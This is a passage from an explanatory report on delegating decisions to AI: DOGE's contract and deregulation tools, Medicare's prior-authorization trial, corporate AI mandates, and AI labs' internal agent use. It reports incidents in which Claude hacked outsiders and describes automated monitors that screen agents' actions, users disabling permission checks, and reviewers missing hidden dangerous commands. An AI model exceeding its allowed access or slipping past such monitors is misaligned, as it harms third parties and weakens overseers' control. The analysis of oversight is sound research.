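OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, relies less on the model's own values. It ranks instructions in a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then the wishes of users. The model may not pursue aims of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or collecting computing power. On long tasks it should stay within a scope that people have agreed. Versions from late 2025 also include the principle that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped.

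Judging by these documents, the companies want similar conduct while oversight works but differ about what a model should fall back on if it fails. Anthropic hopes that Claude would still behave decently because it has good values. A model that mainly follows the chain of command is easier to correct, but it might also serve whoever had seized control of that chain. Anthropic's approach may therefore appeal more to people who worry about dictators, while those who worry about AI having its own opinions may prefer OpenAI's.

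But the documents mostly instruct models and do little to bind customers. A benefits office could buy either company's model, dismiss the officials who hear appeals, and let the model refuse claims. The office itself would have removed the oversight, so the model would not have undermined it.

The companies also keep most of the control for themselves. Anthropic once worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to ask around 1,000 Americans which principles an AI model should follow. Obsolete dismisses this as "market research" because the company alone decided what to do with the answers.

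Models don't always behave as the documents require, either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who also wrote the post on handoverism, reproduces a list of Anthropic's failings by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. One item concerns incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration best explained the incidents and that they weren't evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked the letter back.

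### Who stood to gain

Zvi's *AI #174* records that Ball had joined OpenAI only in June 2026. The man who named the silent consensus therefore works for Anthropic's main competitor, which is a reason for caution, especially since his phrase proved so useful to his employer. But he described the expectation as common across the industry, which includes OpenAI, and an accusation that also covers the accuser's own colleagues is more believable than one aimed only at a rival. Altman and Wang made no such admission and deserve more suspicion.

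Anthropic had even more at stake. It had gone public the week before the Axios report, around 19 November according to Zvi's *AI #195*, and had raised $81 billion in the largest share offering in history. Its shares fell below their first-day price on the day of the quarrel (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). A chief executive in that position would want to deny that his company planned to put machines in charge, whatever he believed. He would also have to be careful, since shareholders can sue the head of a listed company for misleading them. But a lawsuit over Amodei's private views on democracy would be very hard to win, so the legal risk makes his denial only slightly more credible.

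In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that the ability to "reason, analyze, synthesize, decide, and create" can now be produced at scale, according to The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic*. The company was therefore selling decisions, among other things. This fits Amodei's account of automating tasks, and it gives Anthropic a financial reason to want its customers to automate as many tasks as possible.

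Political pressure pushed every company towards the same language. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey earlier in 2026, which Castro cites, 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77 percent worried that such centres would raise electricity prices. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, said in the week of the quarrel that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents". Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed this backlash. They could have had this fear whether or not they thought handing over decisions was wrong.

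An executive who wanted a handover and one who feared it would both have spoken against it that November, so their statements are weak evidence of which view they held. Actions that involve sacrifice or heavy spending are better evidence. Amodei answered Calvin by listing such actions by Anthropic, including its clash with the Defense Department, its delay of a powerful model called Mythos and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power, its heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and its removal in 2026 of a promise to stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe. Anthropic has taken real losses to keep some decisions away from AI, but they are far smaller than its spending on systems that can make the other decisions.

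## Automating government decisions

US federal agencies have used AI to help choose which contracts to cancel, which regulations to repeal and which medical procedures to pay for. They had been doing so for almost two years by the time AI executives were quarrelling over which of them wanted machines to govern. The technology executive Elon Musk led much of this work for the first few months as head of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that President Trump set up in January 2025. Musk staffed it partly with software engineers who had never worked in government.

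### Engineers instead of politicians

People wanted to put engineers in charge of government long before AI. During the Depression, a movement called Technocracy attracted a large following in the United States and Canada. The historian Jill Lepore described it in an interview with the journalist Chris Hedges. Technocracy Incorporated, based in New York, wanted to end elections and have scientists and engineers run the economy. Under its plan, there would be no banks or politicians, people would have numbers instead of names, and the engineers would make sure everyone received goods. The movement's leader, Howard Scott, wanted to replace money with certificates that measured energy.

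In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), Lepore argues that today's technology leaders are reviving this programme. She calls government by machine the "artificial state". She thinks it arose largely by accident during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but that a few men who run huge companies now want to replace liberal democracies with their own rule. She says they took their picture of the future from a small range of science fiction they read as boys, and treated H. G. Wells's warnings about conquest as instructions.

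Her most striking evidence concerns Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman. A stunt pilot who had lost his farm in Saskatchewan, he became national chairman of the Canadian Technocracy movement. Canada outlawed the movement and briefly jailed him. He later led the antisemitic Social Credit Party, and in 1950 he moved his family to South Africa, which had recently adopted apartheid.

The movement, the ban and Musk's family tie to Haldeman are documented, but the claim that Musk and others are reviving Technocracy is an analogy. Haldeman died in 1974, when Musk was two. Scott's followers wanted to abolish prices, whereas Marc Andreessen wants buyers and sellers to decide almost everything. Scott's engineers would have answered to nobody, while DOGE took its power from an elected president, who could withdraw it. The closest resemblance is the belief that a good engineer can reorganise an institution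 he has only just entered, which DOGE tested at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

### Ninety thousand contracts in thirty days

In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer DOGE sent to the VA, put the number of contracts there at about 90,000, while the VA says it was 76,000. A hundred reviewers working eight hours a day for all 30 days would have had 16 minutes for each of 90,000 contracts. Lavingia had founded a small e-commerce company and had no experience in health care or government. He started on 17 March and used AI to help write an AI tool, which was working the next day.

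ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and showed it to half a dozen experts, who all called it flawed. The code fed roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to old OpenAI models available at VA. Lavingia instructed the models to mark a contract as "munchable" unless it directly supported patient care, but didn't explain how VA works or which contracts the law requires. The tool produced a list with more than 2,000 munchable contracts at the top and the supposed value of each.

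The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases had the correct figures. It also labeled a core part of the VA's purchasing system "munchable". Better models would probably have avoided some of these mistakes, but the instruction was also poor, because hospitals depend on a lot of work that doesn't involve direct patient care. One contract that was on the list and was cancelled paid for maintaining a gene sequencer that researchers used to develop cancer treatments.

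Lavingia gave the list to VA employees and said no contract ended "without human review". VA said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. Employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the defence to 255 characters.

This was formally delegation of the first degree, since the software only advised. It is unclear how much its advice influenced officials. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts from the software's list among the nearly 600 that VA had cancelled, but officials might have chosen those anyway. Two dozen is only about 1 percent of the list, so either the reviewers rejected most of the tool's suggestions or VA hadn't disclosed enough for anyone to know. VA could sign a cancelled contract again, but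 a laboratory might have lost its staff or samples in the meantime.

Lavingia was more candid about the tool than the department was, telling ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said VA staff had corrected the errors. DOGE dismissed him after he gave a magazine interview. ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked VA's inspector general in June 2025 to investigate the cancellations, and that VA declined to say whether it would keep using the tool.

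### Repealing rules and writing them

DOGE had a larger plan for federal regulations, built around a "Deregulation Decision Tool" described in a presentation dated 1 July 2025 that the *Washington Post* obtained. The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations* (2025) reports that the tool was meant to review 200,000 regulations and identify those that the law no longer required. DOGE hoped to remove half of the 200,000 by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* (Thubron) puts the projected savings at $1.5 trillion. This is delegation of the second degree, because the software would also draft the paperwork for each repeal and lawyers would edit it.

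Geek News Central (2025) reports that, according to the presentation, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had already used the tool to make "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections", and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used it to write "100% of deregulations". The presenters had reason to exaggerate because they wanted other agencies to adopt the tool. Three employees of the housing department confirmed a smaller claim, that AI had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations, perhaps more than a thousand. One of them said the tool had sometimes misread the law and wrongly reported that a regulation went beyond it, according to a passage reposted in Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*.

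That employee caught the mistakes, which is how the second degree should work. But if a lawyer needs an hour to compare one regulation with the law behind it, 100 lawyers would need a year to check 200,000 regulations. DOGE's timetable allowed about half a year for the whole process, including public comments.

Public comment is the other check. An agency that wants to repeal a rule normally has to publish the proposal, answer objections and give reasons that a court can review. The National CIO Review's *Federal Deregulation Accelerates with DOGE’s New AI-Powered System* reports that DOGE's lawyers had approved the tool and that the tool's proposals would go through this procedure. But according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, a presidential memorandum had told agencies they had "ample cause" to skip the procedure and repeal certain rules immediately.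 For those rules, once the lawyer had edited the software's draft, nobody else might check it for mistakes unless somebody sued.

In November 2025 Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. Its January deadline passed with most federal regulations still in force.

The Transportation Department wanted AI to write rules. In December 2025 a presenter showed more than 100 of its employees how Google's Gemini could draft a proposed regulation, ProPublica reported the following month. He typed in a few keywords that an audience member had suggested, and Gemini produced what looked like an official notice. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual regulation, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

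The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work and staff could do the rest. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with Gemini producing the draft in no more than 20 minutes. According to notes of a January meeting, he said the department didn't need even a very good rule and that "we want good enough."

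This is also the second degree, because officials still check and issue each rule, though they may not check it well. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump took office, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, who used to run its AI work, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt.

An agency uses a rule's preamble to explain why it chose that rule over another, and courts read the preamble to check whether the agency reasoned its way to the decision. The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into a preamble "word salad". If officials choose a rule and Gemini writes the explanation afterwards, a judge may be reviewing reasons that nobody had.

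An employee quoted by ProPublica said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. The department's broader claims about AI may have been partly for show. Zerzan called his department the "point of the spear" of a wider effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to use AI to draft rules elsewhere, and one of them dismissed the claim as marketing.

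### Medicare's trial

The contract and regulation tools affected the public indirectly, but the decisions in the fourth case determine whether particular patients get treatment. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled Americans, has mostly let doctors treat patients first and bill afterwards. On 1 January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year trial in six states called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). For more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain, doctors in those states must either get approval beforehand or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

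Six private companies handle the requests. Their software compares a patient's records with Medicare's coverage rules, which the trial doesn't change. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, CMS says that only a licensed clinician may recommend against payment, so refusals are delegation of the second degree. The requirement covers only refusals, so it would allow software to approve requests by itself, as the VA's software does with survivors' claims.

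CMS had good reason to look at these procedures. Skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, cost Medicare $10.3 billion in 2024, and average spending per use had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years.

But the companies struggled from the start. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six between January and March. The New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Virtix Health, in Washington state, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals. In Ohio, Innovaccer's website for requests was due to open on 5 January but still wasn't working on 5 February, when an extension from CMS ended. Genzeon took full responsibility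 and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the clinical reviews were unaffected.

A delayed decision can do more harm than a wrong one, because patients can't appeal until they receive a decision. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran who couldn't walk because of back pain. The company refused his injection after three weeks, and getting it approved took another four. The newsletter campaigns against the trial, and his case was presumably one of the worse ones. But a survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to be approved.

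*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes "widespread delays and denials of care" and reports of harm. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that sued to get the records. Hanson is more cautious and notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. Most of CMS's complaints were also about ordinary bad administration, so the letters provide little evidence of how accurately the software judges a medical file.

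The best evidence on the trial's effects comes from two university researchers, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they compared the change in the six trial states after January with the change everywhere else. Steroid injections in the spine fell by 15 percent more in the trial states, and the other procedures by 19.5 percent more. Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having to ask permission, which might deter some doctors even if a clerk approved every request.

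The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a procedure. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the share is up to 25 percent, and that CMS's own actuary warned that this gave the companies "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". A company loses its fee if the patient wins an appeal, but that is a weak deterrent. Suppose a procedure costs $2,000. At 25 percent, a refusal earns the company $500, and an approval earns nothing. If one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals, and all who appeal win, a wrong refusal still earns $450 on average. CMS can also cut a company's pay for poor quality, but how much this reduces the incentive depends on how closely CMS checks.

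In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the notice launching the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* that the notice affected the rights of patients and doctors so much that CMS should have sent it to Congress first. The finding is about authority moving from a government agency to private businesses, which can happen with or without AI.

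The trial was still running in late November 2026. In July the Senate had voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had voted to cut off its funding, but that bill stalled. The temporary law that funds the trial expires on 11 December. Unless something changes, the trial will run until the end of 2031.

### Whether the final say was real

Defenders of these projects can point out that a person kept the final say in all four. They can also reasonably complain that writing a federal rule can take years, and that people keep getting hurt while a better safety standard is delayed. VA's press secretary said that, as far as the department knew, nobody had ever reviewed all its contracts before. If so, some contracts had probably continued only because nobody had checked them.

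In a 2025 paper on AI and free societies, Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier argue that AI systems would treat similar cases alike, whereas human officials are subjective and emotional. They acknowledge that a government run this way might be harder to understand and leave people less free. Because Lavingia published his code, outsiders could find its faults, which they could not have done with an official's hunch about which contracts looked wasteful.

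The letters to Medicare's contractors also support the defenders, because they show that CMS had not given up control. The agency noticed the problems within weeks, demanded corrections and threatened to withhold payment.

Giving a person the final say takes time, however, and saving time was the reason for using AI. A 20-minute draft saves the Transportation Department little time if a lawyer then spends three months checking it against the statute and the accident reports. If the lawyer spends only an afternoon on it, the department saves far more time but gives up most of the check. The defenders' two arguments therefore weaken each other, since the projects move faster when people review the work less thoroughly.

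The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a more general objection in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They argue that bureaucracies and AI models both work by simplifying, which always discards information. The VA's test of direct patient care, for example, left out the gene sequencer. A human official who meets an odd case can use it to work out what the policy should mean. A statistical model trained to do well on average tends to apply its existing categories, sometimes with great confidence.

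They also deny that a better model would solve the problem, because officials at every level have to weigh aims that no formula can compare. During the Depression, for example, the agency that ran public works had to choose between projects that would revive the economy and projects that would put jobless people to work immediately.

### Did belief in general AI inspire DOGE?

Farrell and Shalizi also claim that speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, "helped inspire" DOGE. They start from a view of bureaucracy in which leaders give orders and the lower ranks lose or distort them, whereas AI agents would simply obey. Someone who accepts this view and expects AGI within a year or two can fire experienced officials without worrying about who will do their work.

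Their most direct evidence is a conversation one of them had shortly after the 2024 election with a person close to DOGE. Asked whether firing many experts would endanger national security, the person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. The reply expresses the belief that Farrell and Shalizi describe, but it comes from one unnamed person who may have had no influence.

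Hammond, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote enthusiastically of "DOGEmaxing", by which he meant letting software "eat the state". Dean Ball, who later named the silent consensus, wrote in March 2025 that chief executives would soon be able to say "jump" to millions of AI agents. He noted "with interest" that Republicans were also arguing for a president with complete command of the executive branch. He went on to draft much of the administration's AI plan. According to a magazine report cited by Farrell and Shalizi, Ball told a conference at Yale that the future would bring "AI as governments". He did not recommend such a future in any of these remarks, and by October he was urging an audience at Harvard to resist it.

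These texts came too late to have inspired DOGE. Ball's essay and the paper by Bullock, Hammond and Krier appeared in March 2025, when DOGE was two months old, and Hammond's "DOGEmaxing" is named after the office. The texts could still have justified DOGE's work or encouraged people to continue it, and the ideas may have circulated in conversation earlier. Farrell also sees Nick Land's influence in the vocabulary, in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* on his blog Programmable Mutter, but shared vocabulary is weak evidence of who decided what.

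There are at least three rival explanations, and the four cases fit them unevenly.

| Explanation | VA contracts | Repeal tool | Transport rules | Medicare trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AGI is near | Little sign | Little sign | Some sign | Little sign |
| Cutting the budget | Strong | Weak | Some | Strong |
| Presidential control | Strong | Strong | Some | Weak |
| Vendors' interests | Weak | Weak | Possible | Strong |

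The desire for presidential control explains the repeal tool better than budget-cutting does, because much of the promised saving would have gone to businesses that no longer had to comply with the repealed rules. Trump's order of February 2025 called for "the deconstruction of the overbearing and burdensome administrative state", which conservatives had wanted for decades before language models existed. Farrell concedes that he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, reads manifestos about technology.

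Lavingia said he used AI because the deadline was too short for people to do the work. He had also once saved his company by laying off 75 percent of the staff and automating their work. Nothing he told ProPublica depends on AGI, and he compared following his tool's advice to driving into a lake, which suggests he didn't trust AI to replace experts. In the four cases, Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at the Transportation Department, came closest to expressing that trust. He told a conference that many people see humans as a "choke point", and predicted that humans would fall back to monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions".

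Farrell and Shalizi treat AGI speculation as one of "many overlapping causes". Their explanation is most useful for showing why officials might not worry about losing staff, which the other explanations leave out. A budget director who fires half an office normally has to worry about the work it did, and even a president who wants obedience needs somebody competent to obey him. Someone who expects AGI next year can expect it to meet both needs. One remark by an unnamed acquaintance shows that this idea was circulating. Messages in which DOGE's leaders gave it as a reason for particular dismissals would show that it influenced them. By contrast, the orders that set the deadlines and the contracts that pay for refusals are on the public record.

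## Pressure and delegation inside companies

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an engineer used AI because his deadline left no time for people to do the work. Since 2025 many technology companies have put their staff under similar pressure, by ordering them to use AI or by setting targets they could hardly meet without it. The companies say little in these orders about who should make decisions. But employees who have to produce twice as much have less time to check anything, including the AI system's work.

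### Orders to use AI

In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that using AI by reflex was now "a baseline expectation". In the email, reproduced in full in Shopify's *Reflexive AI usage* (2025), he added questions about AI to performance reviews and required teams that wanted more staff to show first why AI couldn't do the work. He wrote that employees were welcome to try opting out, but he couldn't see that working because he considered stagnation "slow-motion failure".

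The rule about staff probably does the most to move decisions from people to software. A manager who wants a second person to check refunds has to prove that software can't do the job. A good checker helps mainly by catching mistakes before they reach a customer, and that benefit is hard to show to a finance department.

Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning app Duolingo, announced in April 2025 that his company would be "AI-first". According to HR Grapevine (2025), Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, assess employees on their use of AI, and let a team hire only if it couldn't automate more of its work. Some longtime users said they were deleting the app. In August, according to Fortune (2025), von Ahn told the *New York Times* that the company had never laid off a full-time employee and didn't plan to.

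By April 2026 he had dropped the assessments. Munis (2026) reports in *‘I’m not going to force you’* that employees had asked whether he just wanted them to use AI for its own sake, and that he decided the company was pushing something that "in some cases did not fit". A spokesperson said that Duolingo's AI tools assist people but "don't make decisions". The reversal concerned how the company judges employees, and Munis reports no change to the rules on contractors and hiring.

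Other companies have used rewards and threats. The marketing-software company Omnisend gives outstanding AI users a raise of 2 to 4 percent. At Meta, employees ran a leaderboard of the 250 colleagues who used the most tokens, the units of text that AI models process. An employee can climb such a leaderboard by leaving an agent running all night, while time spent reading its output doesn't count. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools.

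However, ordering employees to use AI doesn't guarantee that they will. In a survey by WalkMe, a company that sells software for getting staff to use other software, more than a third of employees said they had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer.

### A firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what happens after such an order. It studies an unnamed mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the main version.

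The company gave the researchers records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, but took no part in the analysis. The average active developer's monthly pull requests roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, and compared that with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer started and kept growing as they used AI more. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. The date of the order itself made little difference. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. The median pull request grew from 35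 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Human review didn't keep up. By the end, the company was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
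| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Review by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

People were reviewing more pull requests, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes. A developer can still undo such a change, so this is delegation of the third degree.

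The code didn't get obviously worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Because these measures miss security holes and hard-to-maintain code, He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. A supporter of delegation could fairly conclude that much of the old review was a waste of time. However, reviewing also teaches colleagues how the program works, and the company might not discover they had stopped learning until somebody had to repair the program by hand.

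*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder version of the pattern in 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of merged pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that rate held steady after coding agents arrived. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very productive people accounted for it.

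The company with the doubled output fits that explanation. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more comments. Reviewers have more code than they can read, but they don't seem to trust it more because AI wrote it.

### Inside the AI laboratories

The companies that build AI use it more heavily than anyone else, and two of them have published figures. Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads". It uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

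Claude led under 1 percent of the work covered by Anthropic's index in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models for the ratings.

A model might rate itself too highly, although that alone wouldn't explain such a fast rise. The records may be a bigger problem, because the index could miss some of the decisions that people still make. Two researchers who decide over lunch which idea to drop, for example, might leave no trace in Slack. The scale also has only a few steps, so if Claude needed slightly less direction on many similar tasks, those tasks could all move from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time.

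In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A second system flags around 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a person.

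Approving a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take about 17,000 full-time employees working for a month. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. People can't approve every action at this scale, so their control depends on whether the software picks the right 50 cases for them to review.

Outsiders can check only some of this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic in a 5 November 2026 report, which Globaia summarises. METR estimated that AI progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed, but acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic itself reports that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety.

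OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. An intervention shows that somebody was paying attention, but the agent might have succeeded without it. People may also have checked the results of tasks in which they did not intervene.

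By mid-August OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a human researcher worked. Planning made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced, and the company says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. The amount of text is a poor measure of authority, though, because an important decision, such as to train a bigger model, can be stated in a few words.

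Ordinary users divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that people usually made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

### Users who stop approving each step

Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action by default, but users could turn this off. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. The rate at which people interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent.

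Anthropic interprets this as trust that builds gradually, but acknowledges in its study, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, that some users may have been changing the default to suit their preferences. Users who disliked the agent also probably wouldn't have stayed for 750 sessions, so their departure may explain part of the difference.

The interruptions suggest that some experienced users still watch the work, but an interruption can come too late if the agent has already deleted a database or sent an email.

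Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let it run some commands without asking permission. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### Why approval becomes a habit

Careful approval takes the same effort each time but rarely prevents harm. Suppose a person took over from Anthropic's internal monitor, which blocks one action in 47,000, and spent ten seconds on every action. She would work for about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks, between dangerous actions. In that time she would learn, correctly, that the next action is almost certainly fine, and she would also learn that nothing happens when she stops reading.

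Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6 percent overall of the dangerous commands hidden among their routine requests, while the company's automated check stopped 89 percent of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. People might be more careful with their own code, although they would also have more reason to hurry.

Experts who do stop to think can still follow a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and the option of consulting advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others, although both groups had been trained to use AI. The trial was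 small, but it suggests that training doesn't protect people from a wrong answer that sounds right.

People who use AI may also lose the skills they need to check its work and to take over if it fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 percent afterwards. The study wasn't an experiment, so AI may not have caused the drop; the patients or the workload may also have changed.

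Anthropic responded to habitual approval mostly by replacing human approvers with an automated check, rather than by asking people less often and about more important things. It has a commercial reason to do this, since it reports that business customers who use the check submit about 25 percent more pull requests. Its software goes back to asking a person after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

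In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend the automated check from Claude Code to most of its Claude apps. The company says its published evidence comes specifically from Claude Code. A program can often recognise a command that would delete a folder, but might have more trouble with an email that would ruin a friendship.

### Asking a chatbot what to do

People also hand over decisions in their private lives, without pressure from a manager. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude's consumer app. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and another, Raymond Douglas, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

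They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that wasn't their own, or act against their own values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project in a forest might wrongly come to believe the forest was only scrubland. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but send in a comment written by AI that didn't reflect her opinion.

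Severe forms of these were rare, and the most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were much higher when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. In one group of conversations, users kept asking what to say to someone they were dating, and Claude wrote complete messages with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". The users appeared to send them with little or no change, then came back for the next one. In another group, people called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

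Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. They found some people who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, including one who commented, "it wasn't me". The researchers don't treat deference as harmful in itself. A driver who has a satellite receiver and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but she still controls where she goes.

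Users rated the riskier conversations more highly than average, which is the study's most worrying finding. Companies train models partly on what users like, so they could be unintentionally training models to take over more of people's decisions. Among conversations that users sent in with feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed, and the study couldn't identify a cause.

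### Tasks are easier to count than authority

Most of these measurements count work that AI systems do, and few record who can overrule them.

| What researchers or companies counted | Result | Can a person still undo the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests at one firm that no person reviewed (He and colleagues) | 11% to 32% | Usually, if somebody notices a fault |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads (Mint) | Under 1% to 26% | Yes, a person supervises |
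| Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks with a human intervention (OpenAI) | Over half | Yes, but tasks without one may get less attention |
| Sessions in which users approve nothing by hand (jc-aiwiki) | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones | Often, but not after a deletion or a sent message |
| Conversations with a severe risk of false beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | Under 1 in 1,000 | Yes, until the user acts on the advice |

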